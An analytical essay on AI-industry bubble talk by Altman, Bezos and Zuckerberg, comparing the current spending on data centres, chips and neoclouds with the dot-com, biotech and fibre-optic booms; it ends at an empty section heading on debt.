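# What Altman, Bezos and Zuckerberg say about an AI bubble, and how they defend the spending

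## The dot-com crash and the AI spending boom

Within two months in 2025, three of the most prominent people in the artificial intelligence (AI) boom accepted "bubble" as a description of it, and all three kept investing. On 14 August Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told reporters over dinner in San Francisco that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. On 18 September Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said on the Access podcast that earlier infrastructure booms had ended in too much debt and failed companies, and that the AI boom might end the same way. On 3 October Jeff Bezos, founder and executive chairman of Amazon, told Italian Tech Week in Turin that AI was "a kind of industrial bubble".

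The three men give different reasons for continuing to spend on AI. Altman thinks the excess lies with other investors and companies, Bezos thinks society gains even when investors lose, and Zuckerberg thinks spending too little is the greater risk. The precedent for all three arguments is the dot-com crash, the collapse of internet and telecoms shares between March 2000 and October 2002.

### What people mean by a bubble

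A bubble is a period in which prices or investment rise well beyond what later earnings can justify, and then fall sharply. Nobody can observe future earnings, so people can be certain that a boom was a bubble only in hindsight. As of December 2026, they can still reasonably disagree about whether AI is in one.

They also disagree because they mean different things by "bubble". Someone who calls AI a bubble may mean that the shares are overpriced, so buyers have paid more than the profits will ever repay, even if the companies are sound and their products popular. They may instead mean that companies are overbuilding, adding more capacity than buyers will pay for when it is ready. Either can happen without the other, since overbuilding can ruin lenders even where no shares trade, and shares can be wildly overpriced in an industry that builds almost nothing. The harshest meaning is that the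 technology itself is worthless, so any price was too high and the buildings will never find a use.

Edwards (2025) made a similar distinction in *Sam Altman might be right*, published in Fortune five days after Altman's dinner. Edwards described a classic bubble as one in which the asset is never worth its price, or is worth close to nothing. The examples were Dutch tulip bulbs in 1637, priced at ten times an annual salary, and the mortgages that banks gave before 2008 to people who could not repay them. Edwards judged that AI was not a bubble in this sense, because OpenAI already had revenue of about $13 billion a year. Edwards treated share prices separately, quoting a Bloomberg columnist's observation that 2% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, made up almost 40% of its value.

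The revenue figure shows little beyond the fact that OpenAI is not worthless. Investors were then discussing a $500 billion valuation for the company, about 38 times that revenue, and that revenue doesn't account for expenses.

Microsoft founder Bill Gates put the contrast more simply later that autumn, in remarks quoted in Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*. He said AI was not a bubble like tulip mania, where people later decided that "there was nothing there". He compared it instead to the internet bubble, when something profound happened but many imitators burned through their capital, and said many of today's investments "will be dead ends".

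Altman, Zuckerberg and Bezos all take the same position as Gates. Altman has complained about overpriced shares and, in later remarks, about companies overbuilding without a buyer lined up. Zuckerberg described overbuilding with borrowed money. Bezos cited the biotech bubble of the 1990s, in which investors as a group lost money but the world still got a couple of life-saving drugs. All three are admitting to a bubble in investment, and none of them thinks the technology is worthless. Altman told the same reporters that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Warns of AI Bubble Amid Soaring Industry Investment* (2025), which relays The Verge's account of the dinner.

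Some of their peers concede even less. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April 2026 that, at least for Amazon, AI was neither overhyped nor a bubble and that the returns would be appealing. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that January that a telltale sign of a bubble would be if all the talk were about technology firms and none about, say, a successful drug that AI had helped through clinical trials. Kiplinger quotes both. Nadella's test is a reasonable check on whether the technology is useful, but it does not help much in judging whether share prices are justified, as the dot-com years showed.

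### The dot-com crash

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on the exchange where most large US technology companies trade, stood at about 750 at the start of 1995. It rose 86% in 1999 alone and closed at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000, nearly seven times its level five years before. Over the next two and a half years it fell 78%, closing at 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002, after many technology firms had failed to deliver sustainable revenue or profits, according to TMTPost. Shares had been overpriced, and telecoms companies had also laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed at the time.

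After falling 78%, the Nasdaq had to rise to about four and a half times its low to recover. It did not close above its March 2000 peak until April 2015.

Pets.com, which sold pet supplies online, is the failure people remember. It raised $82.5 million when it went public in February 2000 and announced that November that it was closing. Amazon, which owned a large stake in Pets.com, survived, but its shares lost more than 90% of their value between December 1999 and the autumn of 2001. Amazon made its first full-year profit in 2003. Its share price did not pass the 1999 high until 2009, so investors who bought at the peak waited ten years to break even, even though they were right about the internet and the company.

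For the AI boom I would look hardest at a different company

Cisco, which sold the routers that direct internet traffic, made real profits, and in March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Its shares then lost more than 85% of their value and did not regain their 2000 peak until December 2025. Its quarterly sales kept rising until January 2001, ten months after the shares peaked, then fell by about 30% in a single quarter. Many of its customers had relied on outside funding to build, and they stopped ordering when that funding ended.

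### How large the AI boom is

Capital expenditure is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, together spent about $410 billion on such assets in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives their plans for 2026.

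| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| Total | up to about $740 billion |

That is a rise of about 80% in one year, using the top of the ranges. Some of the money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI accounts for the growth. Kiplinger puts AI spending above that of earlier build-outs, including railroads, electricity and the internet. Edwards cites an Apollo Management estimate that data-centre spending was already adding as much to US economic growth as consumer spending in August 2025.

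The commitments for later years are larger still. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the cloud company Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October. This total isn't comparable to one year's capital expenditure because it includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. But a signed lease is much harder to cancel than next year's budget, so the companies will have to pay a good part of the total even if demand disappoints.

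The companies paying for the AI boom are far stronger than Pets.com was. They had large, profitable businesses before it began, and for several years they could pay for data centres out of their own earnings, but that is becoming harder. The Next Web reports that the building has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their capital expenditure.

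### Nvidia's record quarter and the fall in AI shares

Much of this money ends up with Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. On 17 November 2026 it announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia posts $115.8 billion revenue in first quarter since Huang resignation* (2026). That was 103% more than a year earlier, a fifth more than the previous quarter's $96.2 billion, and above the $109.1 billion that analysts had forecast. Net income was $65.3 billion, more than half of revenue.

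Three days later Nvidia's shares fell 13.8% in one session.

The slide had begun in October. On 6 October the Nasdaq closed at 27,599.79, its second record in two days, and Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum*, 2026). A month later, after voters in the US midterm elections had backed limits on data centres, the index entered a correction, a fall of more than 10% from a high (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). On the worst day, 20 November, the Nasdaq lost 5.3% and closed at 22,617.73 (Associated Press, published by NPR as *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026). It was then 18% below its 6 October close. Nvidia's rival Advanced Micro Devices fell 13.3% the same day.

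Prices then partly recovered. On 27 November the Nasdaq gained 2.3%, though it was still heading for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that on 4 December the index dropped 2.4% to 24,186.78 and Nvidia lost another 7.8%. That close left the Nasdaq about 12% below its 6 October level.

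By dot-com standards this is mild so far. In 2000 the Nasdaq lost 34% in the first five weeks after its peak.

It is also hard to say how much of the fall reflects doubts about AI spending. Nvidia had its own troubles. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, resigned as chief executive on 12 November, returned before the end of the month, and then faced questions from senators about Nvidia chips that had ended up in China. Reuters also cites fears of tougher AI regulation after the Democrats' election victory, and expectations that interest rates would stay high. But high rates push down the price of most shares, and on 20 November most stocks outside technology rose, while on 4 December more of the S&P 500's members gained than lost. That pattern looks more like a loss of confidence in AI than a general scare about rates. The Associated Press, in *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's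 gain* (2026), says the deeper worry is whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to make the chips and data centres worth their cost.

Investors also kept buying. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, sold shares to the public at $83 each that month, in the largest offering ever. The price reached $115.10 on the first day, fell to $88.30 on the second, and later dipped briefly below $83.

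Nvidia's revenue is largely other companies' capital expenditure. Its record chip sales show that companies are building data centres, but they are weak evidence that customers will pay enough for the AI services those data centres provide. Cisco's sales were also setting records well after its shares had started to fall. Some of the demand for Nvidia's chips also depends on Nvidia itself, which expects AI labs supported by its own balance sheet to provide "roughly a quarter of our business next year", according to Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*.

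Better evidence would come from the people and businesses who pay to use AI. Xinhua reports that OpenAI's sales to them were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. That was nearly four times the figure Edwards cited in August 2025, but nearly 20% below the company's own target for the quarter.

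## Sam Altman: investors are overexcited, but OpenAI's spending will pay off

Altman made his argument to ten reporters over dinner at the restaurant Dalida. OpenAI had released its GPT-5 model a week earlier and angered many users by withdrawing an older one. Nearly everything he and the other executives said was on the record, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*.

Altman said, "When bubbles happen, smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth" (Nolan, *Wall Street isn’t worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is*, 2025). His example was the internet in the dot-com years. Some AI start-ups with three employees were raising hundreds of millions of dollars, at valuations he called "insane". He said some investors would get "very burnt", but he expected the long-run value of AI to outweigh their losses.

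He also said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres "in the not very distant future", and that economists would call this reckless.

These positions are compatible, since some companies in a bubble may still be worth their price. But a three-person start-up is an easy case, and we can infer little about OpenAI's own price from Altman's complaint about such firms. When he said that "someone" would lose a "phenomenal amount of money", OpenAI was negotiating a share sale that valued it at $500 billion, up from $300 billion a few months before, according to Ars Technica's *Is the AI bubble about to pop?* The buyers that October included SoftBank, T. Rowe Price and the Emirati fund MGX, Fortune (2025) reported. It was a secondary sale, so the money went to existing shareholders and not to OpenAI. Insiders were selling to the kind of investor Altman had just described as overexcited.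 People with all their wealth in one company have good reasons to sell some of it, so the sale doesn't show that the price was too high, but Altman gave no argument that it was right.

### Spending $300 billion to sell $400 billion

Altman defended the data centres by saying that OpenAI could "spend $300 billion and sell $400 billion in services," and that without the data centres it would keep disappointing its customers. Axios' *Sam Altman* gives the fullest account of this part of the dinner.

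Altman said OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them, as Roytburg reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (2025). He also told the reporters that most of the new capacity would go to inference (running finished models for customers), which brings in money as it happens. He said OpenAI already made a profit on inference and lost money only because of the cost of training new models.

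The $100 billion gap between the two figures is not profit, though. OpenAI also has to pay for electricity, staff and research out of the $400 billion. Altman gave no period for either figure, and the period matters a lot. Suppose OpenAI spends the $300 billion at the start and the sales then arrive in equal yearly amounts. The annual return works out roughly as follows:

| Running costs as a share of sales | Sales arrive over 5 years | Sales arrive over 10 years |
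| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 6% |
| 15% | 4% | 2% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The ten-year column is also too optimistic. Chips are the largest part of an AI data centre's cost, and companies usually write them off over five or six years, so OpenAI would probably have to buy a second set before all the sales came in.

I would expect training to be the deciding cost, but Altman set it aside. "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company," he said. But he also said OpenAI would always be training the next model, and it has little choice while competitors release new models every few months, so training is a running cost. He thought OpenAI could probably turn a profit and stay ahead if it had to. He was speaking over dinner, though, and may have meant the two figures only as an illustration.

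### OpenAI's commitments since the dinner

In late September 2025 Altman visited the data centre that OpenAI's partners were building in Abilene, Texas. Asked about a bubble, he said that over the decades OpenAI will operate, "there will be booms and busts" (Landymore, *Sam Altman Warns That AI Industry Is Due for a Spectacular Implosion*). A company can take that view only if it can pay its bills during the busts.

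On 1 November the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman on the BG2 podcast how OpenAI, with $13 billion in revenue, could take on $1.4 trillion in computing commitments. According to PPC Land, Altman replied that revenue was well above that, then offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares and added, "Enough."

Altman gave a better answer on X five days later. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had suggested that the government might backstop loans for AI chips, and Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He argued that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, and that if OpenAI failed, others would carry on the work. In a passage quoted by LexisNexis' *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build own AI infrastructure*, he said it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure and keep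 the gains. He put the commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and expected revenue to reach an annual rate above $20 billion by the end of 2025 and hundreds of billions by 2030.

In February 2026, OpenAI cut its spending plan to about $600 billion of computing capacity by 2030, Futurism reported. Altman's earlier figure of $1.4 trillion ran to about 2033, so the shorter period may explain some of the apparent cut.

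By July, Altman thought OpenAI had been too cautious. He said it had "badly undershot" on compute because he "got psyched out by the financial markets" (Podcast Alpha, 2026, *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute*). *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (龙) is another account of his remarks that summer. In it, he explained that OpenAI had worried in 2025 that revenue would not keep up with the compute it was buying, and had started consumer and media businesses partly to make use of the chips. Altman said the worry now sounded absurd, because the industry's revenue had grown faster than anyone expected.

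The revenue figures mostly support him. Sales were running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, about two and a half times the rate he forecast for the end of 2025. They would have to grow by a bit under 60% a year to reach $300 billion by the end of 2030, a much slower pace. But spending $1.4 trillion over eight years averages $175 billion a year, three and a half times current sales, and OpenAI was already missing its own revenue target for the quarter.

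OpenAI's losses are harder to measure because it is private and does not publish full accounts. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose losses reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. That implies OpenAI lost very roughly $12 billion in that quarter. The figure is more than a year old, and we can't tell from the growth in sales since then whether the losses have shrunk.

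Altman expects demand for compute to come from things nobody can do yet. In early December 2026 he told a podcast run by the venture capital firm a16z that "we are on the eve of the singularity", a point at which technological change becomes too fast to predict. With enough compute, he said, people could use the next generation of models to invent things they could not have invented before, from new chips to perhaps space elevators (APPSO, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西*, 2026). If he is right, the world may well need more data centres than anyone has planned, but it would still be unclear who would profit from them.

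### The neoclouds

By September 2026 Altman was also pointing to excess among the neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, often bought with borrowed money. He told the Sources podcast that he trusted OpenAI's own plans, but that some neoclouds were planning enormous amounts of capacity without enough revenue or buyers, which he called "unsustainable silliness". He also conceded that the whole industry could suffer if such overbuilding spread and caused economic trouble, according to 华尔街见闻's *Altman：算力需求再旺，也撑不起这样的疯狂扩张*.

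Elon Musk was blunter, writing on 25 October that more than 200 neoclouds could face "guppy-level death and consolidation" because lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'*, also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 80% of neoclouds will stop operating by 2030.

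CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, has plenty of customers but is still in danger. At the end of June 2026 it had a $104 billion backlog of contracted revenue, but also $35.6 billion of debt against $5.5 billion of cash. It borrowed another $4.2 billion in September. In October the price of insuring its debt implied a more than 60% chance that it would default within five years. Such prices tend to overstate the odds, since sellers want extra payment for taking the risk, but lenders were clearly worried. Duprey adds that CoreWeave lost $709 million in a single quarter.

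The neoclouds' backlog will turn into revenue only if their customers can pay. A few AI labs account for much of their business, and OpenAI alone had agreed by September 2025 to pay CoreWeave up to $22.4 billion. If a lab cannot pay, the neocloud still has to repay the loans it used to buy the chips.

Everyone in this argument seems to think the risk lies with someone else. Musk said SpaceX, which owns his AI company xAI, was safe because it had already raised $40 billion in debt and had income from its Starlink satellites. CoreWeave told Osmonbekov that lenders distinguish between speculative capacity and companies like itself that have contracts and creditworthy customers. Some of them may be right, but Gartner's figures for data-centre owners in general are gloomier. The owners need $8.6 trillion in revenue to cover their financing and capital costs, while AI revenue from those data centres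 is forecast to be $3.6 trillion.

### Counting the same buyer twice

Altman went to South Korea in early November, needing both memory chips and billions of dollars in new funding (Jie, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, 2026). He met about 50 Samsung executives. Samsung had already sold its entire 2027 output of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. Altman reportedly told the executives that suppliers were counting some of the demand twice (Dobler, *Altman warnt Samsung vor doppelt gezählter KI-Nachfrage*, 2026).

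He explained this at a Semafor event on 16 November. For a long time there was essentially one supplier of AI chips, so it could ask buyers such as OpenAI what they needed and plan accordingly. Now there are many chip companies, and each tells its own suppliers that OpenAI will buy all its chips. 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026) has the longer version of his remarks.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong without anyone lying. One buyer needs 10 gigawatts of computing equipment (data-centre capacity is usually measured by the power it draws). Three chipmakers each expect to win 60% of the business, so each prepares 6 gigawatts. No single plan is unreasonable, but together they come to 18 gigawatts. If the buyer splits its order evenly, each chipmaker sells about 3.3 gigawatts and has 2.7 left over. The companies that make memory for all three see orders for 18 gigawatts and may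 build new factories to match.

The buyer's demand in this example is real, which is why Altman could also say that the data-centre build-out was solid. If the buyer's needs grow by 50% a year, it will want all 18 gigawatts within about a year and a half, and buying the surplus early will have made sense. At 20% growth, this takes more than three years, and by then much of the equipment is out of date. As Duprey describes it, Altman was worried about this sort of mismatch in timing.

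Duprey reports that the memory maker Micron has committed more than 75% of its shipments for its 2027 financial year, and that the chief executive of Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) says demand exceeds supply. Both reports are consistent with a real shortage, but they would also be consistent with double counting, at least until the buyers finish choosing. Binding orders with money paid up front would be more convincing evidence of real demand, because someone has to pay even if the chips turn out to be surplus.

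Altman is not a neutral source here. A customer trying to buy memory in a sold-out market might get a lower price by persuading suppliers that demand is weaker than it looks. OpenAI also helped to cause the problem. In September and October 2025 it announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of its own chips made with Broadcom. A supplier that heard those announcements and Altman's promise to spend trillions could reasonably have built more.

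### Whether the excess can stay with other companies

If a neocloud that rents to OpenAI goes bankrupt, the damage to OpenAI may be small, because the data centre's next owner will want a tenant and may charge less. Bankruptcy is a bigger problem at unfinished sites, where construction may stop and leave OpenAI without capacity it had planned on.

I worry more about funding. If OpenAI is still spending more than it earns, it needs investors to keep putting money in, and those who have just lost money on neoclouds may not want to. At the Semafor event, interviewer Reed Albergotti asked whether Anthropic's share offering would leave too little money for OpenAI. Altman said it was not a worry, because the past year had seen "way too much investor demand and not enough supply", as Constantin reported in *‘Heroes have flaws’* (2026). In August 2025 he had described that sort of enthusiasm as a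 sign of a bubble, but now he was counting on it. AI shares were already falling as he spoke, and Nvidia's had lost almost 29% in a month, according to Duprey.

Albergotti also raised Nvidia's guarantee of roughly $105 billion for OpenAI's data centre in Ohio. Altman answered that people still trusted Nvidia's guarantees very much and, given its profits, probably should. But Nvidia earns those profits by selling chips to OpenAI and other companies building for AI. A slump that stopped OpenAI from paying would probably also reduce Nvidia's sales, so the guarantee is weakest when lenders would most need it.

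I don't think Altman can treat the excess as other people's problem. OpenAI might survive a crash that bankrupts most neoclouds, as Amazon survived the dot-com crash, but it would need enough cash or willing lenders.

### Amazon's sold-out capacity

Andy Jassy, who denies that AI is a bubble for Amazon, has the best evidence that there is no general glut. In an October 2026 interview with a16z, which 华尔街见闻 published as *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026), he said Amazon had sold its capacity for 2026, nearly all for 2027 and a good part for 2028, and was still turning away meaningful demand. He also said AI sales at its cloud business had passed an annual rate of $25 billion within three years.

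Jassy also explained why Amazon is less exposed than it looks. It has to start a data-centre building two years ahead, but the building lasts 30 years. It buys the servers only a few months ahead, and most server contracts run for five years and break even in about three. If demand falls, Amazon can leave a building empty and not order the servers. This is a decent answer for Amazon's shareholders but bad news for the chipmakers, which are preparing to fill the orders Amazon can skip.

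Jassy gave no figure for how much of this demand comes from the labs that Altman says everyone is counting on, but their share is probably large. He described demand as a barbell, with AI labs using vast amounts of compute at one end and companies using AI to cut costs and raise productivity at the other. OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years, and Anthropic, in which Amazon is a large investor, is also a major customer.

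Amazon is not double counting in Altman's sense, since it already has customers for this capacity. The risk is that the labs cannot pay in 2028 for what they reserved in 2026. Their ability to pay depends on their own sales and on investors continuing to fund them.

Amazon would be safer with a broader set of customers. They would come from the middle of Jassy's barbell, the ordinary software that companies already run. Most of that software does not use AI yet. Jassy says inference is still about ten times too expensive, but he expects nearly all of it to use AI in five to seven years. By then, most of the servers Amazon is installing now will have reached the end of their five-year contracts.

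## Jeff Bezos: an "industrial bubble" that benefits society

Bezos made his argument in Turin after John Elkann, the chairman of Ferrari and Stellantis, recalled the internet crash and said he was instinctively cautious. The Singju Post has the full transcript.

Bezos began with what happened to Amazon when the internet bubble burst. Its shares fell from $113 to $6, and employees' parents called to ask whether their children were all right. But every month while the shares were falling, he said, Amazon gained customers, made more gross profit and lost less money as a percentage of sales. He concluded that a company's share price does not always reflect how its business is doing.

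He then said that investors in an excited market struggle to tell good ideas from bad ones, so they fund both. As an example, he said they were giving a couple of billion dollars to teams of six people with no product, which is unusual. But he thought AI was real, and that its biggest effect would be to raise quality and productivity at every manufacturer, hotel and consumer-goods company.

Bezos said a banking bubble like 2008 is "just bad", while an industrial bubble can even be good, because the inventions survive after investors lose their money. He cited 1990s biotech, which produced a couple of life-saving drugs even though its investors "all lost money". He also cited the dot-com years, when the companies that laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt but "we got to use it".

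Some reports misquote Bezos's main sentence. *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as saying that societies benefit from "those investors". The Singju Post, PPC Land and The Hill all have "those inventions", which fits the biotech example he had just given.

Amazon is a favorable example for Bezos's argument. It was still losing money in 2000, and it survived partly because it had raised about $670 million by selling bonds in Europe that February, weeks before the Nasdaq peaked. A company with equally good sales but worse timing could have failed.

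### Bezos's 2026 interviews and his own stake

On 20 May 2026, Andrew Ross Sorkin of CNBC (2026) asked Bezos whether people should worry about a bubble. Bezos said that even if AI turned out to be a bubble, "you shouldn't worry about it", because it was driving investment, much of which would prove healthy.

He also said the good ideas "will pay for all of the losers". If he meant that investors would recover their losses, this is more optimistic than what he said in Turin, because anyone who spread their money widely enough would at least break even. But he may have meant that society would benefit overall, since his next sentence was about civilisation.

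Bezos has a large financial stake in the AI boom. He is a large shareholder in Amazon, and he has invested in the AI start-up Perplexity, as Free Malaysia Today's *AI in an ‘industrial bubble’ but will benefit society, says Bezos* (2025) noted. He is also co-chief executive of Prometheus, which is building AI tools for engineers who design physical objects. Prometheus raised $12 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of about $41 billion, according to CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026).

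Prometheus had not released a product, and investors were paying more than $270 million for each of its about 150 employees. That is uncomfortably close to the behaviour Bezos described in Turin, when he was already an investor in the company. Much of the money goes on compute, some of which Prometheus rents from Amazon.

Bezos put his own money into both funding rounds and would share in any losses. He can afford them more easily than someone whose pension is invested in AI shares.

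### How investors can lose while users gain

If investors put $100 billion into data centres and get only $40 billion back, they lose $60 billion. Other people may still gain, because customers often get more from a service than they pay for it. Society gains overall if those benefits to others exceed $60 billion.

But the $100 billion could have paid for something else. If other businesses would have returned $105 billion to the investors and given customers $20 billion of benefits, the net gain would have been $25 billion. The data centres would then have to provide more than $85 billion of benefits to others to be the better use of the money.

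There is good evidence that such benefits can be large. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). He counted only profits above the normal return on capital and risk. He estimated that innovators capture 7% of the value in the first year, and that imitation and newer products then reduce those extra profits by 20% a year, leaving innovators with about 2.3% after five years.

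Nordhaus applied these figures to the dot-com years, when computer, software and telecoms companies gained close to $6 trillion in market value. In his example, that rise made sense if the companies could keep 90% of the gains from faster innovation. If they kept only the historical share, the rise should have been about $400 billion. He suggested that the bubble came partly from investors overestimating how much innovators keep.

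This supports Bezos's claim in June that the gains from inventions "can't help but be shared", but it is bad for shareholders, who keep less of those gains.

But Nordhaus's estimate describes how the value of innovation in general is divided, not whether a bubble produces more useful inventions than steady investment would. If investors had spent half as much on AI, many of the same discoveries might still have arrived a few years later. Bezos's argument holds only if the extra spending was worthwhile, which is much harder to establish.

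Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) gives a reason to think an industrial bubble can benefit society. It describes a pattern in five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century. Speculators overbuild the new infrastructure, a crash follows, and the infrastructure they built then helps the technology spread through the rest of the economy. Perez argues that this spread also depends on governments reforming institutions after the crash, a condition Bezos leaves out.

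### What biotech investors lost

Bezos understated biotech's benefits and overstated its losses. In *Biotech's Dismal Bottom Line*, Hamilton (2004) counted more than a hundred new drugs and vaccines, which had helped several hundred million people. Public biotech companies had accumulated more than $40 billion in net losses.

Those were the companies' losses, though, and shareholders can make money from a loss-making company if its research raises the share price. Hamilton also reported what a dollar invested in January 1981 would have become by the end of 2003:

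| Investment | Value at the end of 2003 | Approximate annual return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biotech share index | $7.92 | 9% |
| 20-year US Treasury bonds | $11.94 | 11% |
| Dow Jones index of large US companies | $20.78 | 14% |

So biotech investors as a group made money, but they would have made more by lending to the US government, at much lower risk.

The return on biotech stocks depends on the dates chosen. Gary Pisano of Harvard calculated that someone who bought shares in all 340 biotech offerings from 1979 to 2000, and held them until January 2001, would have earned 15% a year. That was about the same as the Nasdaq's return, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2007).

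Cleary, McNamee and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing long-term value creation after biotech and non-biotech IPOs, 1997–2016*, followed 319 biotech companies after they went public. More than half lost market value. But all 319 together were worth $249 billion when last measured, against $156 billion of net capital raised, so the winners' gains outweighed the losers' losses. A matched group of companies from other industries had raised slightly less and was worth $553 billion.

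It is less clear that the bubble produced the drugs. Genetically engineered drugs took 10 to 15 years to win approval, so most of those Hamilton counted must have come from research that began before the bubble of 1999 and 2000. In that bubble, investors excited about the human genome pushed biotech shares up 170% in four months, but four years later the personalised treatments they had hoped for were still mostly hypothetical.

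Cleary and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 46 biotech companies that went public in 2000. The companies with the newest, least proven technologies got the highest valuations, but none of them turned those technologies into a line of products over the next ten years. Companies with established technologies did much better.

### Who got the fibre

Fibre is a better precedent for Bezos's argument. Deseret News reported that companies spent $35 billion in two years laying 100 million miles of it, and that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active in 2001.

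That figure probably exaggerates the waste. Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut* cites an even lower estimate from Merrill Lynch, but industry executives replied in the article that digging the trench is most of the cost, so it makes sense to lay spare fibre while the trench is open. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separated the US routes that companies owned from those they swapped or leased among themselves, and found excess only in the swaps and leases.

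Even so, the price of capacity between major US and European cities fell about 70% in each of three years, according to *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002). At that rate, capacity that cost $100 at the start cost less than $3 at the end.

Global Crossing ran up $12.4 billion of debt building its network, and investors once valued it at nearly $50 billion. CBS News' *Global Crossing Settles For Less* reported that two Asian companies agreed in 2002 to buy 61.5% of it out of bankruptcy for $250 million, and that its shareholders got nothing. One buyer later withdrew, and ST Telemedia of Singapore bought the whole stake for the same price.

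In 2004, Tyco sold its undersea network to the Indian company VSNL for $130 million. That was about 4% of the network's market value at the height of the bubble, which was more than $3 billion, according to Network Computing's *India's Tata Group Acquires Tyco Network At Bargain Price*. Business Standard's *VSNL acquires Tyco for $130 million* noted that another Indian company, Reliance, had bought FLAG Telecom for $211 million that January.

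The new owners had paid so little that they could profit at prices that had ruined the previous owners, and their customers benefited. But part of that benefit was only a transfer from owners to customers. If a price falls from $100 to $3, a customer who would have bought anyway gains $97 and the owner loses $97. Society as a whole gains from the new uses that cheap capacity makes possible, such as online video.

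Much of the fibre from the 1990s was never connected to anything, yet companies are laying new cable, according to Communications of the ACM.

### How long AI hardware lasts

Fibre-optic cable that had no customers in 2001 still worked a decade later, and its owner could increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. AI chips, by contrast, lose value even when unused, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity.

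An analysis in Fortune (2026) puts the useful life of AI chips at about three years, not the five or six that companies assume. After that, a chip no longer earns enough to cover its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. Rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip fell from more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) notes that Amazon itself cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five in 2025, citing faster technological change.

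Others think chips last longer. Meta lengthened its estimate the same year, according to the National Law Review. The research firm Alpine Macro argued in Fortune (2025) that better software can make a five-year-old Nvidia A100 two to three times as fast as when it was new, and that inference often does not need the latest hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) concluded that AI chips stay useful much longer than critics estimate.

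Rental prices have since given the optimists some support. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, so three years looks too short an estimate of a chip's useful life while compute is scarce. But Bezos's argument depends on the chips still being useful after a crash. In a glut, customers can choose newer chips, and the old ones may not earn enough to pay for their electricity.

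The rest of a data centre lasts much longer. Substations and power lines can last 40 years or more, longer than Amazon's 30-year buildings. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on chips and servers and $4 billion on the building, cooling and power connection. If it goes bankrupt and a buyer takes over the site five years after that spending, the chips may be nearly worthless, but most of what the $4 billion bought would still be useful. The power connection could be especially valuable, because a new one can take years to get. With fibre, a far larger share of the original spending survived.

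Bezos did say "inventions", though, and those include software, chip designs and better ways of training models. If the boom mainly leaves behind knowledge, short-lived chips are less of a problem.

### How much of the boom rests on debt

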